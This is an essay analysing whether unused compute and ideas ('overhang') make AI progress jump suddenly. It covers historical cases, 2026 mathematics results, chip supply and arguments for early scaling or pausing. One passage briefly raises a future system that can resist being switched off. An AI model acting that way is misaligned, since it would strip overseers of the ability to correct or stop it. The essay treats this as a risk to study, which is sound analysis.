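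The Transformer supplied the missing part in 2017: a method that kept improving with more text. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers already saw attention as a way to train faster and carry information across long passages. Even if the Transformer had been invented in 2015, researchers would have needed larger budgets to use the available text. GPT-3 appeared three years after the Transformer.

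GPT-3's size was only slightly ahead of the trend. The largest language models of its kind had grown about elevenfold in a year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 17 billion in a Microsoft model in February 2020. GPT-3 came three months later with 175 billion, about ten times more. At the earlier rate that increase would have taken almost a year, so GPT-3 arrived some eight or nine months early.

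Some of GPT-3's abilities changed much more abruptly. OpenAI also trained smaller versions on the same amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions, while the full model solved almost all of them. The models' error at predicting text fell smoothly with size. The jump in arithmetic reflected both a threshold effect and a modest increase in spending, so someone who looked only at arithmetic could have mistaken it for the release of a much larger overhang.

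Developers took years to use up the text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, almost 1,500 times as many as GPT-2's collection contained. That increase took nearly six years, a rate of about 0.54 orders of magnitude per year, which is close to ordinary growth. Computing power limited the pace, because training on a hundred times as much text takes at least a hundred times the compute, whereas Bostrom had imagined a machine absorbing a great library in weeks.

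### Mathematics in 2026

Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for AI, began rising well before the famous results. The record on Tier 4, its hardest part, rose from 13% in late 2025 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) to 38% in early 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reported that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

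These scores do not form one continuous trend. Todd's figure may cover the easier tiers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June the group corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. A model that scored 38% would then have solved about two thirds of the sound problems. Part of the later rise may therefore come from the corrections.

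A series of solved problems followed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of the series to May, when OpenAI announced that a model had settled a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. It was the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem.

On 5 September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. A month later OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share solved in full at 63%, with another 27% solved in special cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture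 about a function that governs how the primes are distributed.

Three explanations are possible. OpenAI may have drawn on unused capacity by putting far more computing into mathematics than before. Its newest model may have crossed a threshold of ability when OpenAI already had the chips to run many copies of it. Or models may have improved steadily, with the progress going largely unnoticed until the results became famous.

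The scale of the spending is evidence against stored computing as the main cause, because OpenAI could have afforded 10,000 agents a year earlier. OpenAI told reporters that its work on Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars" and used roughly 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's compute spending of $50 billion for the year comes to about $5.7 million an hour. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used for customers in October 2025 could have generated that many tokens with GPT-5 in about ten minutes.

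The October results needed even less. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of the thinking available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost was between $400,000 and $4 million.

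The second explanation fits better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) traces the effort to a "step change" in the performance of an internal model, and to rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Once the model was good enough, OpenAI could try it within weeks on thousands of problems that mathematicians had accumulated over decades, though the success rate was still only 9%. If many problems in such a backlog are about equally hard, a small improvement in ability brings hundreds of them within reach at once.

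Published knowledge was another stock. Patel thinks the models succeed through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields when few people know all the fields involved. Those ideas had been in print for years, but a mathematician who wanted to combine them had to learn each field first. The persistence comes from cheap computing. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and Williams thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

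There is also good evidence of steady improvement. Patel describes a 2023 model that could not reliably add four-digit numbers, a 2024 model that could barely solve any problems in a high-school contest, and a 2025 model that won Olympiad gold. Working mathematicians had noticed the change before September. Abrishami found that 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

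Slightly weaker models had also come close to the same results. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. The two efforts may not have been independent. OpenAI started after hearing rumours, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether its model had been trained on the pair's sessions. If they were independent, the new model replaced many months of expert guidance with 88 hours of computing. That is a large gain in speed but a much smaller gain in what people and AI could prove together.

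The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also followed a partial result. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the centre line of a certain strip. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver. The complete proof came six weeks later.

Most forecasters were nevertheless surprised. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Yudkowsky noting that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The result came nine years before that date and 24 years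 before Tao's, but these gaps measure forecasting errors, not breaks in a trend. Traders on a prediction market had done better when they had a numerical score to follow. In May, when the record was probably still near 38%, their odds in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a score of about 68% by the end of the year, with only a 4% chance of 90% or more.

In 2026, models most likely improved quickly and became able to solve research problems at a time when many such problems were waiting and many copies of a model could be run cheaply. A direct test would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol 10,000 agents and the same 4,000 problems. If it solved nearly as many, OpenAI already had an inference overhang, but if it solved almost none, the ability was new.

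### How large and how fast the releases were

| Case | Newest essential part | Wait before someone used it | Lead over the earlier trend | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labelled photographs, 2010 | 2 years | 3 to 6 years | Errors fell about as fast until 2015 |
| AlphaGo | Large image-reading networks, 2012 | 3 years | 4 to 5 years | Ratings rose about 1,000 points a year until 2017 |
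| GPT-3 | The Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | Under 1 year | Training compute grew fivefold a year |
| Chess programs | No single part | Decades | At most about 4 years | Steady growth |
| Mathematics in 2026 | A capable enough model | Probably months | No numerical trend to compare | Still under way |

The waits are short because many people look for ways to use new chips and data. If capacity grows threefold a year, the unused amount grows by a factor of 9 to 27 in two or three years. Someone who predicts a thousandfold release needs to explain why nobody would use the capacity for about six years, or why it would grow much faster than usual. The best candidates for such a release are methods that nobody has thought of and problems that many people have worked on without success.

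None of the AI jumps measured here amounts to ten years' worth of progress, though jumps of that size happen in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists ten jumps of more than a hundred years and five of between ten and a hundred. Jumps are less common in ordinary technologies than this list suggests, because the group went looking for them. Most of the AI cases here are also famous because they surprised people, which makes the typical jump in AI look larger than it is.

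A lead of three to six years still matters if it arrives in a single announcement. The Toronto team's rivals had no warning before the 2012 contest, and outsiders didn't learn of the Navier–Stokes proof until three days after OpenAI's agents found it. But in image recognition and Go, most of the total gain came in the two or three years after the first surprise, when anyone could see that the trend had changed.

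In all these cases, people left capacity unused because they lacked an idea, the data, the money or a good enough model. No law or agreement stopped them from using it, so the cases provide little evidence of how much unused capacity would build up if one did.

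## The argument that scaling early makes progress smoother

Some people want developers to use up spare capacity as soon as they can, so that no large stock is left when a very powerful system arrives. This argument goes back to the 2010 talk by Shulman and Sandberg, and OpenAI later gave it as a reason for building AGI soon.

### The 2010 argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Sandberg largely accepted that computing power equal to a human brain's would become cheap, perhaps by 2040. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg also found it moderately plausible that human-level AI would then improve very quickly, because its owners could copy it and run it fast. Shulman and Sandberg questioned the step in between, that the software for human-level AI would arrive soon after the hardware.

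Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Sandberg suggested that progress might depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably achieve no more than 1,000 working for ten.

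The rest of the argument concerns how much hardware exists when the last idea arrives.

1. The more hardware its owners give an AI system, the more thinking it can do, whether through speed, depth or number of copies.
2. If hardware is the main obstacle, someone will build the first human-level system as soon as a project can afford it. The system will take up nearly everything the project has, so further growth has to wait for new chips.
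3. If software is the main obstacle, chips will go on improving after a human-level amount of computing becomes affordable. When the software arrives, its owners can run many copies at once.
4. An early transition should therefore start gradually, and a late one should be sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

Suppose a project can first afford to run one human-level system in 2040, and that the computing power it can afford doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2040, the project can run two copies in 2042 and four in 2044. If the software arrives in 2060, the project can run about 1,000 copies on the first day.

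The third step treats the missing software as a single last piece. If software instead improves through many small advances, each of which makes more hardware worth using, companies will use that hardware along the way, as chess programmers did for decades. A late but smooth transition is therefore easier to defend than Sandberg thought.

The second step holds up less well today because it assumes that building a system takes about as much hardware as running it, whereas training now takes far more. A developer that uses all its chips for training can therefore still run 100,000 copies on the first day, unless each copy needs an enormous amount of computing per task. The 2010 argument now works better as a claim about training, because scaling early leaves less room for the next run to be much larger than the last.

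### OpenAI's case for short timelines

In February 2023 Sam Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff that follows is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. They expected that if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate and the takeoff would be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. Altman added that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

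Altman used Shulman and Sandberg's forecast as a reason to act sooner. Whether acting sooner helps depends on what developers speed up. If they find better algorithms sooner, AGI arrives when the world has fewer chips. If they pay for more chips sooner, AGI also arrives earlier, but the world has more chips at every date until then.

Sandberg thought researchers could try to remove the software obstacles early, or work on scanning and simulating human brains, but he did not suggest buying more chips. He also suggested institutions that would prepare for a late breakthrough, for example by limiting arms races, and raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to.

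### How far AI demand drives chip supply

Scaling early reduces a future stock of chips most clearly when that stock would have grown anyway. That was a fair assumption in 2010, when buyers of computers and phones paid for most progress in chips, but it is a poor one now. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has been growing about 1.5-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from higher spending, which accounts for more than half of the growth when measured in orders of magnitude. AI demand probably also explains part of the gain in performance per dollar, because it funds chip designers' research.

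TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, attributes its expansion to this demand. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its executives raised the year's capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, citing customers' demand and the new market for AI agents. They also added $100 billion to planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and said TSMC is building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of revenue, three times as much as smartphones. In October the chairman said supply was still far short of demand, as Zheng (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

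When spending on AI rises, manufacturers first move existing capacity from other products to AI. AI chips took only a small share of the most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, their designers could have obtained more by outbidding other buyers. But SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production by 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If that happens, AI companies could raise their output from those lines by only 16%, even if they took all the remaining capacity. This supports Altman's argument, because developers are gradually using up capacity that they might otherwise have taken from other products suddenly.

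In the second stage, manufacturers build capacity that would not otherwise exist. AI already uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. New processors take longer, because developing a manufacturing process, building the factories and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, according to TSMC. Factories for existing processes can open sooner, but some of this year's spending will not produce chips until around 2030.

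This feedback can cancel the benefit of an early start. Suppose that without heavy AI spending, the stock of AI computing power would grow 1.5-fold a year and AGI would arrive in ten years. The stock would then be 58 times as large as now. With heavy spending, suppose that the stock grows at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year and AGI arrives in four years. The stock would then be 46 times as large, so AGI would come six years earlier with nearly as much hardware available. If the spending brought AGI forward by only five years, the stock would be 119 times as large, about twice as large as without the heavy spending.

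### OpenAI's chips and data centers

Early in 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the plan contradicted Altman's reasoning from a year earlier, because more abundant chips would bring AGI forward and make the takeoff faster. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chipmaking equipment the previous year.

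OpenAI has since expanded on a comparable scale. In a later comment, Lovely counted up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals it made in 2025. In June 2026 the company unveiled its own inference chip, Jalapeño, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). Sarah Friar reported in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the chip produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems in a public benchmark. Better inference chips let a developer run more copies of a model on the same electricity, which directly enlarges the inference overhang. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say Altman's rush for hardware showed that his 2023 reasoning was a hollow excuse.

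The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that chips already in use don't build up into an idle stock that could be put to work all at once. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions*, one commenter compared a large pile of idle chips to an avalanche, and steady growth to a fast train carrying the same ice. The danger comes from the sudden release, not the speed. If every new chip goes straight into AI, developers see what each increase in scale does before they attempt the next. Another commenter added that slightly weaker AI will already be doing much of the valuable work when AGI arrives, which leaves fewer easy gains for AGI.

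The chip market of late 2026 fits the first part of this reply, since nearly all AI chips are busy, which makes a sudden, very large training run harder. Busy chips offer less protection against a sudden increase in the number of capable AI copies, because a developer can install a much better model on its customers' chips within weeks, and every additional chip makes that increase larger.

A critic in the same discussion used two thought experiments to show that speeding up progress does not always make it smoother. If all of the next century's technical and economic progress happened tonight, very powerful AGI would appear tomorrow, and the takeoff would be about as sudden as possible. If everyone instead hibernated for 20 years, AGI would come 20 years later, but the takeoff would be no faster. Making a takeoff slower requires speeding up everything *except* the bottleneck. The critic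 pointed out that many people who expect AGI from today's methods, apparently including Altman in 2023, regard the supply of chips as a large part of that bottleneck.

Lovely's criticism of the reason Altman gave therefore holds. OpenAI can defend its building programme by pointing to its customers or the value of steady growth, but not by claiming that the programme keeps computing scarce. The company also no longer expects AGI to arrive as a single dramatic breakthrough and now describes a continuous process, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If progress would be continuous at any pace, OpenAI can no longer justify hurrying as a way to make it smooth.

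### Scaling while budgets are still rising

In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Lukas Gloor (2023) divided the growth of training runs into two phases. In the first, the ramp-up, runs grow because developers are willing to spend more and computing gets cheaper. In the second, the leading developer is already spending as much as it ever will, so growth comes almost entirely from cheaper computing. Scaling early smooths the takeoff only if transformative AI needs so much compute that it arrives in the second phase. If it arrives during the ramp-up, developers could still spend much more, so scaling now mainly makes it arrive sooner.

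Current costs give a rough idea of the difference. The largest run of late 2026 probably used about 5×10^27 FLOP and cost around $3 billion. Suppose no developer will ever pay more than $30 billion for one run, which at today's prices buys 5×10^28 FLOP. If transformative AI needs 10^28 FLOP, its developer will spend about $6 billion and can then attempt a run five times as large as soon as it sees the result. If transformative AI needs 10^30 FLOP, even the full $30 billion will not be enough until computing has become 20 times cheaper. At 1.5-fold a year, that takes more than seven years, and the developer's next run can then grow only 1.5-fold a year. (Better algorithms would shorten the wait in both cases.)

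Gloor argued that someone who opposes limits on compute today must either be confident that transformative AI will come after the ramp-up, or accept a disaster if it comes during the ramp-up in exchange for better odds if it comes later. He thought such confidence unwarranted. He was also sceptical of the trade, because slowing down too late cannot be undone, while slowing down too early may do little harm.

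A defender of early scaling can answer that if a developer waits and keeps its training runs the same size, the gap between those runs and the largest it could attempt widens as the world produces more AI chips. But developers' own purchases cause much of the rise in chip production, so if they all scaled more slowly, the largest possible run would grow more slowly too.

### Learning from weaker systems

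Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument would fail even if developers kept every chip busy, because an early system might find much better algorithms and chip designs. They also doubt that working with successively smarter AIs teaches developers to align them, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers train these systems without understanding the results in detail, and training more of them sooner does not change that.

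Altman had heard part of this from Soares before he published. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* reproduces Soares's notes on a draft that presented releasing weaker systems as a way to *avoid* having only one chance to get AGI right. Soares objected that this would not solve the problem or smooth the sharp changes he expected. In the final version, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to *minimize* such situations. Soares also thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of useful alignment work to do on existing models.

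Proponents of early scaling reply that people learn a great deal from weaker systems. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand what is happening, the economy time to adapt and governments time to regulate. Some of the best evidence comes from Gloor, who disagreed with Altman about compute limits. He observed that policymakers showed little interest in warnings about AI risk until ChatGPT came out. He also considered a world in which someone had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3 many years before 2020. AI would be further ahead in that world, but alignment researchers would have had years to study language models, and Gloor conceded that we might prefer it. He doubted that the same reasoning applied in 2023, partly because nobody knew then whether the next few increases in scale would lead to transformative AI.

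Learning these lessons by scaling early leaves less time before AGI. Suppose scaling early brings AGI forward by two years but makes the last stretch before it six months longer. Researchers lose 30 months of earlier work and gain six months with nearly human-level systems, so the trade is worthwhile only if a month at the end is worth more than five months now. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, thinks time near the end is more valuable because researchers will have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones look like. But he notes that developers could give safety researchers much of this benefit by sharing models with them, without releasing the models widely.

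Weaker systems are most useful for learning about dangers that first appear in a mild form. A government can watch models get better at hacking and strengthen its networks before the next model arrives. It learns much less from them about how a system will behave once it can resist being switched off, and Soares's worry about having only one chance is about this case.

### Whether 2026 meets the conditions

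Early scaling makes a takeoff smoother only under several conditions, and late 2026 meets few of them fully.

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip supply hardly responds to AI spending | Roughly true for a year or so, but false over five years |
| Developers already spend close to their limit on training | No: one developer could still pay for a run ten times as expensive |
| The first very capable systems are expensive to run | Doubtful: the first model to break into AISI's hardest test network did so for a median of $429 |
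| Better methods cannot quickly multiply what existing chips do | Unknown |
| People use the extra warning to prepare | In part: governments now test models, but alignment methods remain imperfect |

The argument is most convincing for training runs over the next year or so. Factories and power supplies cannot expand much faster than planned in that time, so a developer that already keeps its chips busy cannot suddenly train with much more compute. But this limit depends on a shortage of chips and power, which AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to end. If AGI is still several years away, scaling faster in 2026 will probably increase the hardware available to it.

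## The argument that pausing AI builds a dangerous overhang

A pause widens the gap between the largest training runs developers do and the largest they could do, whereas early scaling narrows it. During a pause, developers stop enlarging their biggest runs while factories keep making chips. Opponents of a pause expect the gap to close suddenly once the pause ends, and some think a sudden jump would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced.

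### The 2023 letter and Belrose's objection

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to make fewer chips. No major developer paused in response.

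Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the overhang objection in detail that September, in an online debate about pausing. She argued that a realistic pause would restrict large training runs but not most of the inputs to them. Chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep having ideas they could not try at full scale. When the pause ended, developers would quickly apply the new chips and ideas, and progress would come in a burst. One AI system or a handful of them might then become far more capable before anyone could respond. Without a pause, she expected a slow takeoff.

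She also thought that alignment researchers would make poor use of the pause. Before GPT-3 they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments, most of which she considered wasted or misleading. If a pause left them with nothing stronger than GPT-4, she expected a similar "winter" and therefore little progress before the burst.

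Her remaining objections concerned enforcement. If only some countries paused, development would move to the others. A worldwide pause would need an authority strong enough to impose it everywhere, and Belrose estimated a roughly 30% to 40% chance that a successful worldwide pause would lead to tyranny. She put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1% to 2%. She therefore considered tyranny the main danger of an enforced worldwide pause, and the faster takeoff the second. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely would worry more about the faster takeoff, but would also place more value on the time gained before it.

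One critic in the debate agreed that a fast takeoff becomes more likely if governments pause AI development and then remove every limit, but denied that anyone was proposing this, since advocates wanted a pause to lead to lasting international rules. Belrose replied that those rules would probably never come, so a pause meant as a first step would end up being temporary. They disagreed more about politics than about AI. If limits stay in force, the amount of built-up capacity hardly matters because developers can't use it.

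### Two models of progress after a pause

Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models of what happens when limits end. In the first, the underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers catch up with it afterwards. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays every later system by two years. Stein-Perlman thought the truth lay between the two but did not know where.

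Suppose the compute used for the largest training run grows threefold a year and developers pause for two years. The old curve rises by a factor of nine in that time. If growth after the pause is faster than before, the time needed to catch up is:

years to catch up = length of pause × log(old growth) ÷ [log(new growth) − log(old growth)]

If the largest run grows ninefold a year after the pause, it catches up with the old curve in two years. Four years after the pause began, it is 81 times its original size, as it would have been without a pause, because 9^2 equals 3^4. A hundredfold rise from the paused level takes 2.1 years if ninefold growth continues, or 2.2 years if growth returns to threefold once developers reach the old curve. Without a pause, a hundredfold rise takes 4.2 years.

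Whether this does harm depends on how far away the dangerous systems are. In the table, a critical system needs 10, 100 or 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, and the most dangerous period is the last tenfold increase in compute before it. Developers return to threefold growth after catching up. All figures are in years, and arrival times count from the start of the pause.

| Compute the critical system needs | Arrival with no pause | Arrival with full catch-up | Arrival if the old rate resumes | Last tenfold increase with full catch-up |
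|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.1 |

With no pause, or if the old rate resumes, the last tenfold increase always takes 2.1 years.

The middle row shows the case that opponents of a pause have in mind. The critical system arrives on the same date as it would have without a pause, but people have a year less with the systems just below it and a year more with much weaker ones. If time close to the critical system's arrival is more valuable, the pause leaves them worse off. In the bottom row, developers catch up before the dangerous period begins, so the pause neither helps nor harms.

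The top row describes a pause that starts when dangerous systems are already close. People gain two years to study the models that exist when the pause begins and lose about one year from the climb that follows. The trade is worthwhile unless a month of that climb is more valuable than about two months with the existing models. If the critical system needs only five times today's compute, it would arrive in about 18 months without a pause, so a two-year pause would prevent it from arriving during those two years.

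The argument also depends on how fast developers catch up. If they reached the old curve within six months of the end of the pause, they would cover the first tenfold increase in about five months. A government that relied on watching each new model before permitting the next might see only one or two models during that increase.

### How much capacity a pause would store

The size of the burst depends on what happens to chip production during the pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress. Investors would put less money into chip design, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. The essay places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the overhang effect is larger than the delay, because delay is the direct effect of a pause and overhang is a side effect.

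Readers answered that manufacturers have other customers. Nvidia sold graphics cards to gamers long before it sold chips to AI developers, and businesses would still want hardware to run existing models. They also expected the effects on investment to take several years to appear, because companies had already committed to factories and research programmes.

The point about gamers is now much weaker, because AI companies pay for most of the growth in the chips that matter. Some critics consider the overhang argument indefensible for this reason. They note that demand for data centers has led companies to build and restart nuclear power plants. On this view, much of the hardware that would supposedly accumulate during a pause is built only because developers expect to use it.

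But the point about running existing models has become stronger. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did in 2024 and 2025, it uses less than a quarter for final training runs and half to serve customers. It would still have most of its reasons to buy chips if only larger training runs were banned, but fewer if all research were banned.

Sellers will have delivered about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including about 32 million in 2026 alone. The table gives rough estimates of the stock at the end of 2028 under three assumptions about sales during a pause.

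| Yearly chip sales during the pause | Stock after two years | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 332 million | 6.4 times |
| Stay at the 2026 level | 116 million | 2.2 times |
| Fall to half the 2026 level | 84 million | 1.6 times |

The top row is plausible for a pause that covers only the largest runs, and the bottom row is plausible for one that investors expect to last. A short pause would probably be nearer the top row, because many of the chips and buildings for the next two years are already on order.

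Ideas would also accumulate, though probably more slowly than usual. One commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* thought a cap might push researchers toward much more efficient designs, some of which would also work at larger scale later. Stein-Perlman doubted that developers would ignore such large savings without a cap. The research on scale described earlier gives another reason for doubt, because many of the biggest gains become visible only in large runs, which a pause would forbid.

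If small-scale research continued during a two-year pause at the 1.6-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured, better methods would increase effective compute by a factor of about 2.5. Combined with the hardware figures in the table, the total increase available after the pause would be 4-fold to 16-fold. Without a pause, the same hardware trend and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would increase effective compute about 58-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, developers could therefore recover between a third and two thirds of the missed progress. This estimate supports Stein-Perlman's guess that the truth lies between the two models, but AI systems that can do research on their own could raise the estimate considerably.

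Even that range assumes that developers would know how to use what they had stored, although a pause would take away the practice they get from large runs. A pause would also weaken the feedback by which commercial success with new models attracts money and talented staff to the field. Developers would keep what they knew before the pause, but they would not start where two more years of experience would have taken them.

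In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for historical cases of a technology catching up after an interruption. To count, a technology had to have been improving until something held it back, an important input had to keep improving in the meantime, and the technology then had to advance unusually fast once the obstacle was gone. He concluded that there were no good examples. This is some evidence against full catch-up, but few technologies offer a fair test. A close parallel would need an equivalent of training compute that grew steadily until an outside event stopped people from using more of it, and Stein-Perlman doubted that such a case exists.

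### Whether extra time is worth more in 2026

The case for a pause depends on what people would do with the time and on how much of it they would lose later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive now and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, everyone alive will eventually die, so a patient may reasonably accept a dangerous operation and should wait only while waiting makes it safer.

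For many settings of the model, he concludes that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains the reasoning in an essay on restraining AI development. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. If safe superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. This holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the decision depends on how fast the risk falls.

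Suppose safety research lowers the risk by 3 points in the first year of a pause, 1.5 in the second, 0.75 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth. In that case, the pause should end after about three years. The real models also include how long people would live after a successful transition and how good their lives would be.

Bostrom includes overhang in a list of ways a pause could go wrong. When the pause ends, accumulated compute and algorithms could produce explosive advances, which are riskier than steady progress, and the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. He also worries that a pause might come too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Supporters of a pause reply that one that ends in explosive advances has failed. They want a pause that also restrains chips and algorithms and lasts until there is a consensus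 on safety.

Bostrom's preferred timing would leave less unused training capacity, because developers would already have scaled up before they stopped. But the capacity to run the model would build up during the pause. If developers finish a very capable model and wait a year before deploying it widely, the world's stock of chips could grow 2.6-fold, and its capacity to run agents 4.6-fold at the recent rate. More copies could then start work on the first day than if developers had deployed the model immediately. The pause would have to produce enough safety research or public preparation to make up for this.

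He also deliberately left out the perspective of someone who wants to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), as he explains in an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That perspective gives weight to future generations and favours longer delays.

Carlsmith accounts for other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, by assuming they carry an existential risk of about 0.1% a year. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people receive. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that everyone complies and that the pause has no side effects.

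The same calculation can include the risk from overhang. Suppose that a two-year pause lowers the risk from misalignment by 5 percentage points and that 1.5% of people die in the meantime from causes that superintelligence could have prevented. Even for someone who cares only about people alive today, the burst of progress after the pause would have to add more than about 3.5 percentage points of risk to outweigh the benefit. Carlsmith lists overhang among the possible harms of restraint, because society might not have adapted to the progress that had built up. He worries more that restraint could concentrate power and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states.

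He also doubts that a strict international pause could last for decades, mainly because governments can monitor data centers much more easily than research on algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with 10% of the leading developer's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could do so in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, so catching up would take longer, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

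The overhang objection applies to a pause that can last only a few years, because such a pause will probably end before everyone agrees that AI is safe. But Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to picture a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He would rather have developers meet safety standards at each new level of capability, with restraints that continue after the first approval.

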